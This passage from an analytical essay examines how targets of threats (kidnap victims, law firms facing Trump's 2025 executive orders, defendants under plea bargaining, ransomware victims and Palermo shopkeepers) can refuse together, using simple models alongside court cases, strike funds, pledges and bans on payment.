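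These findings can all be true because the studies asked different questions. Mellon and colleagues asked whether kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay, while Brandt and colleagues asked whether successful negotiations lead to more kidnappings over time. A ransom from one country may encourage kidnappers to take more foreigners of every nationality.

Suppose a kidnapper can't tell where his victims come from until he has them. Each kidnapping costs him 20, and he gets 100 for anyone from a country that pays. If half the foreigners he might meet come from such countries, he makes an average profit of 30 per kidnapping, so he keeps going and takes Americans in proportion to their numbers. He would stop only if fewer than one in five came from a country that pays. Until then, America's refusal to pay reduces his income but doesn't make any individual American safer.

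Kidnappers sometimes know a victim's nationality before they take or buy him. They may have followed a particular journalist for weeks, or bought a captive from another group that had already checked his passport. A country's policy of refusing to pay could then protect its citizens, at least from kidnappers who only want money. But many kidnappings are opportunistic, and the captors learn that a hostage is American only after they have him. By then they have already borne the expense of capturing him, and they can still make an example of him.

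Kidnappers may also still have reason to take a government's citizens after it refuses to pay ransoms. Families and employers sometimes pay, and since 2015 the American government has indicated that it will not prosecute families who do. An American is then less valuable to kidnappers than a Spaniard, but still worth taking.

All of these comparisons are observational. Nobody knows exactly how many Americans and Europeans were in danger in each place, so it is hard to say what a proportionate number of kidnappings would be. Because some payments are secret, some governments are put in the wrong category. In Brandt and colleagues' study, kidnappers who control territory and have good hiding places may both win negotiations more often and kidnap more people, without the first causing the second. Still, the study's result fits the basic logic of group threats better than the idea that each country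 can protect itself through its own reputation.

### The orders against law firms

The third case involved five large law firms, which were rich, well informed and unusually skilled at litigation. Trump signed orders against them in March and April 2025. *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the terms. Agencies were to suspend security clearances, end contracts involving the targeted firm where the law allowed, restrict its employees' access to federal buildings and avoid hiring them. Contractors would have to disclose any business they did with the firm.

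Trump chose these firms at least partly for political reasons. According to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*, Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who investigated Russian interference in that year's election. Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company in a successful defamation case over false claims about the 2020 election. Paul Weiss had employed a lawyer who later oversaw an investigation into Trump's finances.

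The orders could have destroyed a firm. More than 40 per cent of Jenner's revenue came from government contractors, subcontractors or their affiliates, and these clients might leave to protect their contracts. The Justice Department told one client not to bring its Jenner lawyers to a meeting.

| Firm | Response | What happened to its order |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Sued | A judge struck it down on 2 May 2025 |
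| Paul Weiss | Settled | Trump revoked it after a week |
| Jenner & Block | Sued | A judge blocked much of it the same day and struck it down on 23 May 2025 |
| WilmerHale | Sued | A judge blocked much of it on 28 March and struck it down in May 2025 |
| Susman Godfrey | Sued | A judge blocked it temporarily on 15 April and struck it down in June 2025 |

Paul Weiss promised free legal work worth $40 million for causes the administration supported, and agreed to change how it chose clients and hired staff. Other firms then made deals before receiving any order, and the price rose to $100 million or more. Trump said the firms "give me a lot of money considering they've done nothing wrong."

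By most counts, nine firms settled, including Paul Weiss, but CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026) counts ten. The White House valued the deals at nearly $1 billion in total, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*.

### The administration's account

The administration says it was acting on legitimate concerns about these firms. Its lawyers told the appeals court that the case was about judges encroaching on the president's power to address racial discrimination, national security risks and other problems. Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026) reported that a Justice Department lawyer said at a May 2026 hearing that Trump was entitled to make decisions about security clearances and to investigate discrimination. The department also argued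 that the First Amendment doesn't protect a law firm's business relationships, including which lawyers it hires, according to Reuters' *US appeals court questions Trump's push to punish major law firms* (2026).

If this account is right, the orders were closer to warnings than to threats, because the government would in any case have limited its dealings with firms it distrusted. It could then have changed its treatment of Paul Weiss because of the firm's promises about hiring and clients.

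The trial judges didn't accept this. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell found that the government was punishing the firm for its clients, its legal positions and its own speech. She rejected six arguments for dismissing the case, including that some of the order's statements about the firm were merely the government expressing its views. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that every court that had considered one of these orders had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked the order in full.

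The rulings are not final. In March 2026, the Justice Department told the appeals court that it was dropping its appeals, then decided a day later to continue them. The court allowed this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Reuters described the three judges at the May hearing as sceptical of the administration's case. They had still not ruled by 19 November 2026. That day, the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said he could envision the administration taking the case to the Supreme Court, according to Simson (2026), *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*.

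### Did the firms that settled do better?

At first, the law firms that sued were worse off than Paul Weiss, which made a deal. Paul Weiss got rid of the executive order against it in a week, while the firms that sued had to worry about their survival. Judges then removed most of the immediate danger to those firms, and it became less clear who was better off.

The deals may have cost firms less than the announced amounts. Kirkland & Ellis promised $125 million in free work. In November 2026 it told members of Congress that it had done $11.8 million for government bodies and $18.7 million for other causes covered by the deal, about a quarter of what it promised. The firm also said it had turned down several of the administration's requests, including work on renaming the Kennedy Center, without reprisals. Kirkland had an interest in appearing independent, but if its account is accurate, it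 gave up less than a simple model with a fixed demand would predict.

WHIO reported that several of the firms that settled also lost prominent lawyers, who left in protest. Howell had observed that the deals' published terms seemed to postpone the threat of an order rather than remove it.

In July 2026, the Justice Department subpoenaed both law firms that had settled and firms that had sued, asking about their contacts with Boris Epshteyn, the Trump adviser who had negotiated the deals. The American Bar Association, which was suing the administration over its treatment of law firms, had already requested similar information from the government. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes a New York Times report that some settling firms feared an executive order if they resisted the subpoenas. The firms that had already won in court had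 less reason to fear one.

They weren't left alone either. Later that month, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Capitulation to Trump Is a Losing Strategy, Again*, the department tried to disqualify Susman Godfrey from representing the bar association. This may have been an ordinary litigation tactic, since the firm was also a potential witness, but it shows that defeating one order didn't end a firm's conflict with the administration.

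The comparison between the two groups is weak. Of the five firms that received full orders, only Paul Weiss settled. The other firms that settled never received one, so nobody knows how they would have fared if they had refused. Trump also chose his targets for their past clients and employees. A firm that specialises in litigation, as Jenner does, may find it easier to fight the government than one whose clients mainly need the government's goodwill for business deals.

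### Did refusing protect anyone else?

The first court victories did not immediately stop the campaign. On 28 March 2025, judges temporarily blocked large parts of the orders against Jenner and WilmerHale. Willkie Farr & Gallagher still announced a deal on 1 April, and Milbank announced one on 2 April. Later that month, Kirkland settled and Trump issued the order against Susman Godfrey.

No other firm appears to have received an order of this kind after April. The lawsuits may have discouraged the administration, or it may have had less to gain because it had already collected promises from many of the country's largest firms. A single campaign doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

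The threat also seems to have influenced firms that were not named in it. Masnick cites the legal journalist David Lat's finding that large firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reported in September 2026 that small firms, less afraid of retribution, had taken on an outsize share of such cases. If large firms are avoiding this work out of fear, the administration benefited even from firms that made no deal, although their clients could still find lawyers elsewhere.

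### What a court changes

The simple model has no courts. A court can protect a single resister even if everybody else pays.

Let *w* be the chance that a court blocks the punishment, and *L* what the resister loses by going to court. On average, refusing costs her *L* + (1 − *w*)*h*. That is less than the cost of paying, *d*, when

*w* > 1 − (*d* − *L*)/*h*.

If *d* is 10, *h* is 100 and *L* is 2, she should refuse only if she is more than 92 per cent sure of winning. This may help explain why so many excellent lawyers settled a dispute they would probably have won. Howell wrote that no president had ever issued an order like the one against Perkins Coie, so the firms had no close precedent. Kirkland told Congress that it had wanted to avoid both immediate, irreparable harm and long, intrusive litigation. Winning in court doesn't prevent much of the punishment if the clients have left before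 the judgment.

A fast temporary court order reduces this problem. Jenner sued three days after Trump signed the executive order against it, and a court granted it protection that same day. If early protection means a firm that eventually loses suffers only a fifth of the harm, *h* falls from 100 to 20, and a 60 per cent chance of winning is enough to make refusal worthwhile.

Each ruling also gives later targets a better idea of *w*, so a successful resister sets the opposite example from the one Armstrong feared. But Howell pointed out that courts can review such an order only if lawyers challenge it. The firms that settled could benefit from the resulting precedents without risking a challenge themselves.

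Courts protect people who refuse only when they find the punishment illegal. They protected the law firms, but they sentenced Hayes to life in prison and upheld the plea bargaining that led to the sentence. If the appeals court restores the orders, the four firms that refused could still face most of the punishment they avoided in 2025.

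## How can a threatened group protect those who refuse?

If no court will block the punishment, targets have to protect one another or get a government to protect them. They can refuse in such numbers that the threat no longer benefits whoever makes it, share the harm that falls on a few of them, promise to refuse on the condition that enough others do, or press for a law against giving in.

### Plea strikes

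Henry Lummus, a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1937 that if all defendants dared to hold out together, they could break down the administration of criminal justice in any American state. Susan Burton, an organiser who had been in prison, later put the same idea to the writer Michelle Alexander, who published it in the *New York Times* in 2012. In *No Justice, No Pleas*, Crespo (2022), a Harvard law professor and former public defender who wants far fewer people in prison, makes a detailed case for taking the idea seriously.

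In many American cities and states, only 1 to 5 per cent of criminal cases go to trial, and he argues that courts and prosecutors are already at their limit. If another 5 per cent of defendants insisted on a trial, the number of trials would at least double. In a shorter essay, *Defendants, United, Could Strike the State Blindsided*, he lowers the figure to 3 per cent and contrasts it with labour strikes, which one organiser estimates need at least 90 per cent of workers.

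The 3 per cent comes from Dan Satterberg, then the chief prosecutor in Seattle, who called it a healthy trial rate. But he also said his office filed about 7,000 felony cases a year, held 400 to 500 trials and couldn't manage more. That is a trial rate of 6 or 7 per cent, so doubling the trials there would require about 7 per cent of the remaining defendants to go to trial.

Doubling the demand for trials wouldn't end plea bargaining by itself. Suppose 900 defendants in an office like Satterberg's refuse to plead guilty and it can try only 450. The prosecutor has to drop the other 450 cases, but he can still collect guilty pleas from the remaining 6,100 defendants. Refusing together mainly changes the odds for those who refuse. On the federal averages given earlier, a defendant who refuses can expect about 36 per cent more prison time than one who pleads guilty. If the prosecutor drops half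 of the refusers' cases at random, that becomes about 32 per cent less. Those odds would still be terrible for someone like Paul Hayes, who was choosing between five years and life.

A prosecutor might try to get round the shortage by delaying trials or moving them elsewhere. Crespo argues that the right to a speedy trial and the rules on where trials take place make this difficult, and that county prosecutors have no reserve of colleagues to call on. The federal government does have such a reserve, and it sent prosecutors from all over the country to Oklahoma when a Supreme Court ruling flooded the courts there with cases.

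The state could also pay for more trials, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect it would. Crespo replies that even a small strike would require so much money that local politicians might balk. But one discouraging precedent is that lawsuits over prison overcrowding led to a boom in prison and jail building, according to research cited on Harvard Kennedy School's page for a talk by Crespo.

### Strikes that seem to have worked

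Crespo's main example is the prosecution of people who protested at Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2017. Prosecutors in Washington charged 230 of them, some with a felony punishable by years in prison. The city's courts had held only 226 jury trials the year before. More than half of the defendants signed an agreement to stand together in demanding trials. Twenty people pleaded guilty, and prosecutors convicted none of the others. The city later paid $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over the arrests.

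The shortage of courtrooms may not have decided these cases. A judge found that the prosecutors had withheld evidence that could have helped the defence, so the charges might have failed even if each defendant had acted alone. The defendants also shared a cause, and Crespo accepts that defendants with nothing in common but the court they are charged in may be harder to organise.

He also cites a strike involving more ordinary defendants. The public defender's office in Los Angeles once refused to enter guilty pleas for people charged with prostitution, and some private lawyers joined in. For two weeks most of these cases went to trial, and the courts then changed their sentencing policies.

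The best-documented case is in San Diego. *Resisting Mass Immigrant Prosecutions* (2024) describes it using court records, interviews and the memories of its author, who represented several of the defendants as a federal public defender. Since 2005, courts elsewhere on the Mexican border had been convicting dozens of people a day of entering the country illegally. In a single court appearance, each defendant spoke briefly with a lawyer, pleaded guilty in a group hearing and was sentenced. In July 2018 the government brought the programme to San Diego and planned to prosecute up to 100 people a day.

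Defence lawyers there raised so many objections that hearings ran late into the evening, and in September the judges stopped accepting guilty pleas on the first day. A charity and private individuals put up bail for most of the defendants. At first the government deported those who got bail, so it had to drop more than 1,000 cases. From October it let them stay while their cases continued. At least 86 defendants went to trial, and at least 20 of them won. One appeal led to the reversal of nearly 500 convictions. The Justice Department later found that a single misdemeanour could take its lawyers up to sixty hours, and prosecutors never came close to prosecuting 100 defendants a day.

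Fighting the case let many of these defendants stay with their families in the United States longer, and someone else had paid for their release, so most of them weren't sacrificing themselves for anyone. A group doesn't need much solidarity when each member has good reason to refuse.

### Why strikes are rare

When refusing does involve a sacrifice, the prosecutor can use the priority list to stop a strike before it begins, and Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that strikes are bound to fail.

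Crespo thinks sceptics of plea strikes underrate organisers. Arrests are concentrated in certain places, so organisers could build loyalty among neighbours before the police arrest anyone. One 1992 count found that three-quarters of New York State's prisoners came from seven neighbourhoods in New York City. Defectors couldn't hide, because defendants have to plead guilty in open court. Crespo also doubts that a prosecutor could pick off the strikers one at a time before a sudden wave of trials overwhelmed the courthouse.

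A prosecutor who can hold only a limited number of trials can quickly break up a threatened group by publishing the order in which those who refuse will be tried. Loyalty can prevent this. If the people at the top of the list refuse out of loyalty to the others, their trials use up the prosecutor's limit, and everyone below them is safe.

But the people at the top then go to prison. A prosecutor gains most from being severe at the start of a strike, when hundreds of other defendants are watching, and Crespo accepts that leading a strike might bring longer sentences. He suggests starting where the risks are least serious. Misdemeanours are the obvious choice, because they carry light sentences and make up most of the caseload in some courts. A strike could also start with people who already face such long sentences that the prosecutor has little left to threaten them with.

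A defence lawyer can't organise the strike, because each client is entitled to advice that serves that client alone. The law professor Albert Alschuler described a lawyer who, after a judge sentenced one man to ten years, demanded jury trials for all his other clients that day, apparently without asking them. Alschuler condemned this as an "attorney-inflicted sacrifice". Crespo agrees, but he also sees a danger that thousands of lawyers, each for good reasons, would make a strike impossible by warning their clients not to trust the others. He admits that he would have given this warning himself if one of the inauguration protesters had been his client.

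*Resisting Mass Immigrant Prosecutions* recommends that lawyers look for cases where fighting helps the client, or at least does no harm, and press those as hard as they can. This avoids the conflict of duties but leaves out every defendant who would do better by pleading guilty.

### Sharing the harm

A strike fund would protect resisters in a different way. The following calculation is an illustration.

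Suppose 1,000 people each face a demand for 10, and the threatener can carry out ten punishments that each do 100 in damage. If everyone refuses, the group loses at most 1,000. If the members agree beforehand to share that loss equally, each loses 1, a tenth of the demand.

The fund also defeats the priority list. With full insurance, the person at the top gets her 100 back and loses only her contribution of 1, so she refuses. Everyone below her can do the same. A threatener who foresees this knows that ten punishments will cost him 400 and bring in nothing, so he has no reason to start and the fund never has to pay out.

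Sharing the loss works only against a threatener whose means are limited. If he could punish 100 of the 1,000 members, each member's share of the damage would be 10, and they might as well pay him. If he could punish everyone, there would be no unpunished members to share the loss.

The fund also needs more than 100 members to cover ten punishments with contributions below 10 each. People near the top of the list will be eager to join, but someone near the bottom may expect the threatener to run out of punishments before he reaches her, and decline to join. If everyone below the first 100 thinks this way, the fund is no use to those who remain. It is therefore best to set up the fund before anyone knows the order. Fraud is another problem, since a shopkeeper with a failing business could burn it down and blame the racketeers.

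Insurance that covers repairs lowers the cost of refusing, but insurance that reimburses ransoms lowers the cost of paying and so makes policyholders more attractive victims.

A fund cannot cover prison in the same way. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar concede that payments among defendants could defeat the prosecutor's strategy of dividing them. Crespo hopes that a defendants' union could provide such payments and look after prisoners' families. Money can replace lost wages and pay a family's rent. But if prison is a loss of 100 to a defendant and money can make up only 30 of it, she is still 70 worse off even if the fund covers all of that 30. Had she settled, she would have been only 10 worse off.

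In the earlier example of five defendants and one trial, all five would gladly have served two years each, but no court will let the other four serve eight years of Ann's sentence for her. When the threat is death, insurance can only support the people the victim leaves behind.

### Pledges with a minimum number

A target who can't be compensated may still be willing to refuse if she knows she won't be alone. Suppose the 1,010 targets in the running example can sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only if at least 203 people sign, the number at which making the threat loses money. The threatener stays away if that many sign. If only 150 sign, the pledge lapses and everyone pays 10, as they would have without it.

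The pledge removes the risk of refusing in vain, provided that everyone keeps their word and the threatener reacts as expected.

If one signatory in ten will back out, the pledge needs about 226 signatures to leave 203 refusers on average, and more to be safe. The threatener may also go ahead by mistake even though enough people have signed. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, someone who sees 203 names already on the list would lose 5 on average by signing and only 0.5 by not signing, so she has reason to let the others take the risk. Requiring all 1,010 signatures would make each one essential, but then one timid person or one informer could block the pledge.

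The threatener may treat each signature as a refusal, punish the first twenty people who sign, and frighten off the rest. The names are therefore safer with someone the targets trust until enough people have signed, and the threatener should see the list only then.

Defendants who pledge to refuse plea offers can't make the pledge legally binding, because each of them remains free to accept an offer. They would have to rely on loyalty and on being able to see who accepts.

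### Freezing the family's money

A government can remove the need for trust by forbidding everyone to pay. But fines will enforce the ban only if they make paying seem worse to the victim than refusing. If she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, her expected loss from the fine must exceed 90. If the authorities discover half of all secret payments, the fine itself must exceed 180.

Italy tried to make ransom payments impossible. Criminal gangs there kidnapped hundreds of people in the 1970s and 1980s, with a peak of about 75 in 1977. Under a law passed in 1991, magistrates freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives so that the family can't raise the money. The law also prohibits insurance against ransoms.

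Kidnappings became rare during the 1990s, but they had been declining since before the law, and the police had also got better at catching the gangs. The law gave families a reason to borrow from friends and not tell the police, so the official figures may miss some cases.

Italy's freeze on the assets of kidnap victims' families was hardest on people who were kidnapped despite it. In January 1992 a gang in Sardinia seized a seven-year-old boy, Farouk Kassam, held him for almost six months and cut off part of his ear. Italians still dispute whether anyone paid for his release. If the law did deter later kidnappings, it protected other children by limiting what Farouk's family could do for him.

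### Ransomware

Britain is planning a similar ban on ransomware payments. Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would bar public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The ban would apply to hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs. It isn't law yet. The government plans to include it in the National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that it gave no timetable.

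Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that these organisations could be fined for paying, even if the criminals had only stolen data and left the computers running. Other businesses could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities about any payment, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*.

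The ban may change behaviour less than it seems to. HT World's *UK to ban ransom payments by public bodies* reports that when the government proposed an earlier version, the security expert Alan Woodward said British public authorities weren't known to pay anyway. If he is right, the law mainly serves to signal that they won't pay. It should be more convincing than a policy, which a hospital can abandon in an emergency. The signal could be useful because public bodies elsewhere do pay. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), 72 per cent of the local and state government organisations hit by ransomware had paid, more than in any other sector.

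Ransomware victims in general are refusing to pay more often, even without a ban. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites figures from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis showing that the share who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports that 23 per cent of clients of Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, paid in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a new low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15 per cent of clients whose data had been stolen but not encrypted paid. Sophos found a much higher rate, 48 per cent, but it counted only victims whose data had been encrypted. They have more reason to pay, because they may not be able to work without it.

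Coveware thinks that victims have learnt how little they get for their money. When police took over the systems of a gang called LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's reasoning fits the simple model, where the demand is 10 and the harm is 100, so paying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of the harm by more than ten percentage points. When a gang cheats victims who pay, later victims have a reason to refuse, and they can act on it without coordinating.

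So far this hasn't reduced the number of attacks. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000, which made up for most of the fall in the number of payers. If every payer gave $60,000, a payment rate of 28.8 per cent would bring in about $17,000 per attack, so a gang that can break in for less still profits. The refusal threshold *r\** is very high here because leaking a refuser's files costs a gang almost nothing.

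Britain can't do much on its own to protect organisations that refuse to pay. RUSI, a London defence think tank, held a workshop in 2025 for security managers, insurers, lawyers and officials. Help Net Security reports that some participants said most attackers are opportunists who don't choose victims by country, and that British organisations are probably less than a tenth of victims worldwide. If they were 5 per cent of victims, paid as often as everyone else, and then all stopped paying, the worldwide payment rate would fall from 28.8 to 27.4 per cent, and the gang's average income per attack would fall by less than $1,000.

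The ban is more likely to work against criminals who choose their targets. Coveware describes one gang that singles out law firms because they hold sensitive files. Its members pose as technical support when they phone employees, and some have walked into offices to copy files. A gang that goes to so much trouble would probably avoid a target that can't legally pay. But it would look for another one, and the Computer Weekly article *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* predicts that attackers would turn to private companies and small suppliers.

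When an organisation is attacked, the people who rely on it suffer. A hospital banned from paying a ransom may have to work without its records for weeks, and its patients had no say in the policy. The Cabinet Office's announcement includes £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with security, but no compensation for public bodies harmed by obeying the ban. A government that requires hospitals to refuse for everyone's benefit has a strong reason to pay for the consequences, and unlike a group of defendants, it has the money.

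### The shopkeepers of Palermo

In January 1991, Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published an open letter in a Sicilian newspaper telling his "dear extortionist" that he would not pay. He gave the police information about the men who had approached him and explained his decision on national television. Most of the city's other business owners did not support him. On 29 August the Mafia shot him dead near his home.

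Grassi's refusal was public, consistent and plainly sincere, which is supposed to be enough against a single blackmailer. But the Mafia was collecting protection money from most of the city, and by killing him it showed the others that refusing could get them killed.

Italy responded by creating a state fund that compensates business owners for damage if they refuse to pay and report the extortion. It works much like the insurance scheme described above, except that taxpayers fund it. Like that scheme, it can pay to rebuild a shop but could not have saved Grassi's life.

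In 2004 a group of young people in Palermo put up stickers overnight saying that a people who pay the *pizzo*, or protection money, are a people without dignity. This grew into a movement called Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo"). The movement first got thousands of customers to promise to buy from shops that refused to pay, and then published a list of such shops. The first list, in 2006, had about a hundred names, and several hundred more businesses have joined since.

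Shopkeepers who joined gained customers, which offset part of the risk. Each appeared alongside a hundred others, so the Mafia couldn't make an example of a lone resister, as it had with Grassi. Volunteers and lawyers also helped members who went to the police.

It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Addiopizzo. After the Mafia murdered two prosecuting magistrates in 1992, the Italian state arrested many of its leaders, so the shopkeepers of 2006 faced a weaker organisation than Grassi had. The shopkeepers who joined Addiopizzo may also have been the ones in least danger.

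A simulation suggests that the Mafia's weakness mattered a great deal. Elsenbroich (2014), in *Simulating Extortees*, modelled 400 business owners. Some considered only their own prospects and refused when the damage from punishment, multiplied by its probability, was less than the payment demanded. The others thought as members of a group and weighed the same risk against the group's wealth and its members' total payments, so they were willing to refuse at much greater personal risk.

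When all the extorters were Mafiosi who carried out their threats, owners' concern for the group barely weakened the extorters and mainly led to more punishment. In one comparison, the number of punishments rose from 27 with no group-minded owners to 46 when they were half the population and 55 when they were all of it. In the mixed population, owners who looked out only for themselves did better than those who thought of the group.

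When some of the extorters were fakers who never carried out their threats, resistance began sooner, held steadier and hurt the extorters. Elsenbroich suggests that a faker can represent a Mafioso who doesn't dare to punish because the police are watching him closely. If so, collective refusal and policing work best together, because surveillance leaves many threats empty and people who are willing to refuse find out which ones. This is only suggestive, since the decision rule is very simple and the results come from a set of slides rather than a full study. But it fits what happened in Palermo, where one man's refusal in 1991 ended in his death and a hundred shopkeepers refused together fifteen years later.

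### Does anyone owe the others a refusal?

None of these remedies protects everyone who refuses, and the first people to try them are in the most danger. Whether anyone should accept that danger depends partly on whose losses count.

Take the ten resisters among 1,010 targets, and suppose that they act together. If they pay, all 1,010 people lose 10, a total of 10,100. If they refuse and the threat goes ahead anyway, the other 1,000 lose 10 each and the ten lose 100 each, a total of 11,000. If they refuse and the threat ends, nobody loses anything. Let *p* be the chance that their refusal ends it. Refusing leads to a smaller total loss when

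11,000 × (1 − *p*) < 10,100,

which means when *p* is above about 8 per cent. A resister who cared only about herself needed a chance of at least 90 per cent.

For most odds between those two figures, what the impartial resister thinks is right conflicts with her self-interest. In the running example, where it takes 203 refusals to stop the threat, ten people's chance of success is far below even 8 per cent. An impartial resister would therefore pay up there too, unless she had reason to think her example would bring in many others. Grassi may have hoped his would.

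The total doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. At a chance of 8.2 per cent, each of the ten gives up about 82 on average so that each of the other thousand can save 0.82. Some moral philosophers, notably T. M. Scanlon, deny that many small benefits can add up to a reason to impose a large loss on someone. They would compare people one at a time, and a resister who stands to lose 90 more by refusing has a much stronger complaint than any of the others, who can save 10 at most. On this view, refusing would be admirable, but nobody could blame her for paying.

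The impartial side can reply that payments fund the next round of threats, as well as costing those who make them. A shopkeeper who pays the Mafia helps it punish another who refuses. That gives her some responsibility for what happens to him, though not much if she pays because she fears for her life.

Burton told Alexander that an earlier system of racial control would never have ended if some people hadn't been willing to risk their lives. That is probably true, but the people she was praising had volunteered. It is much harder to justify making the choice for someone else, as Alschuler's lawyer did for his clients and as governments do when they refuse to ransom a hostage. Crespo is enthusiastic about strikes, but he declines to say whether defendants should strike because he thinks only those who would face the punishment can decide.

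The people who stand to benefit from resistance also have obligations to the resisters. If the ten resisters stop the threat, they save the others 10,000. If they fail, fully compensating them for their extra losses would cost 900, or less than 1 from each person who paid. Even someone too frightened to refuse can usually afford that.
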